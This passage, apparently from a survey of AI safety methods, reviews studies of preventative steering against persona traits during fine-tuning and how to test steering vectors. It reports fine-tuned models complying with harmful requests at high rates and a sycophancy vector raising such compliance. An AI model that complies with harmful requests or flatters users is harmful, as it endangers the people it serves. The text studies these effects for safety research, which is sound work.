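Grant and colleagues tested whether the protection was selective by repeating the training with every malicious answer in capital letters. Afterwards, the unsteered model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% at a steering strength of 2. Steering at that strength had therefore blocked about half of the harmless capitalization along with most of the malicious behavior. Stronger steering blocked more of both.

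Some vectors gave little protection. The hallucination vector lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in the same model, and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. *Inoculation prompting*, which adds to the training prompts an instruction to show the trait and removes it later, lowered the Qwen3-4B score to 56.3.

Hallucination steering did better on a different task. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. Steering during training hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad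 test of knowledge, while subtracting the vector afterwards lowered them substantially.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers full of hallucinations, with and without the hallucination vector. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from a standard test, which is a behavior MMLU doesn't measure.

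| Model | Complies, no steering (%) | Complies, strongest steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three models, so the vector changed refusals much more than the trait it was named after. A likely reason is that a model instructed *not* to hallucinate often declines to answer. The vector would then capture willingness to answer as well as invention, and training against it would teach the model to decline. Tang and colleagues suggest only that persona vectors may be entangled with refusal. They also note that the fine-tuning data had made the models more compliant, and that steering may mostly have undone this.

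More refusals of harmful requests are a welcome side effect, but side effects aren't reliably good. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while a different safety test showed a small improvement. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, compared the two methods on several tasks. One task trained a small model to confirm users' correct solutions to mathematics problems, which can also teach it to confirm wrong ones. Steering prevented this better than inoculation when the vector came from prompts like the training examples, but less well when the prompts were worded differently. In two other tasks, both methods removed all signs of broader misbehaviour. A reader commented that the rates without either method were only 1.4%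 and 2.6%, on a test with eight different questions.

### Separating the behaviour from the byproducts

A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can often recognise, can give a misleading picture of a steering vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, applied one to a vector for accepting correction and got nearly the same top features as for a vector of zeros. A steering vector is much shorter than ordinary activations, so constants built into the autoencoder overwhelm it. About half the relevant features were also more active on the unwanted side of the pairs, so they should count negatively in the vector, but the autoencoder can't represent negative amounts of a feature.

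The remaining option is to test behaviour. If the pairs have balanced answer letters, lengths and formats, most byproducts of the format cancel. Reports should still break the results down by answer letter and give the share of questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way, because averages hide both differences between letters and shifts in the wrong direction.

Testing a vector on held-out phrasings shows whether its effect depends on the form of the prompts. Open-ended questions are especially useful for vectors from multiple-choice pairs, because they have no answer letters for the vector to favour. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, adding the vector for accepting correction raised GPT-4's rating of that behaviour in Llama 2 7B's open-ended answers from 2.82 to 4.70. Adding the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62, although it had changed the model's multiple-choice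 answers.

Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random noise served the same purpose in the tests of contrastive decoding. Beating the random vector rules out little else. In the invented example, the vector (0, 3), which represents only letter preference, would also beat a random one on questions where "A" is wanted. A better comparison is a vector made from the suspected byproduct alone, for instance from neutral questions whose paired answers differ only in the letter.

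The same idea works for degraded images, where balancing is impossible. An engineer could use the same photographs and the same noise to build two vectors, one from questions that need the photograph and one from questions that don't, such as "What is the capital of France?" The second vector contains the effect of noise when the photograph is irrelevant to the answer. If it reduces hallucination as much as the first, the improvement doesn't come from the model's use of the photograph.
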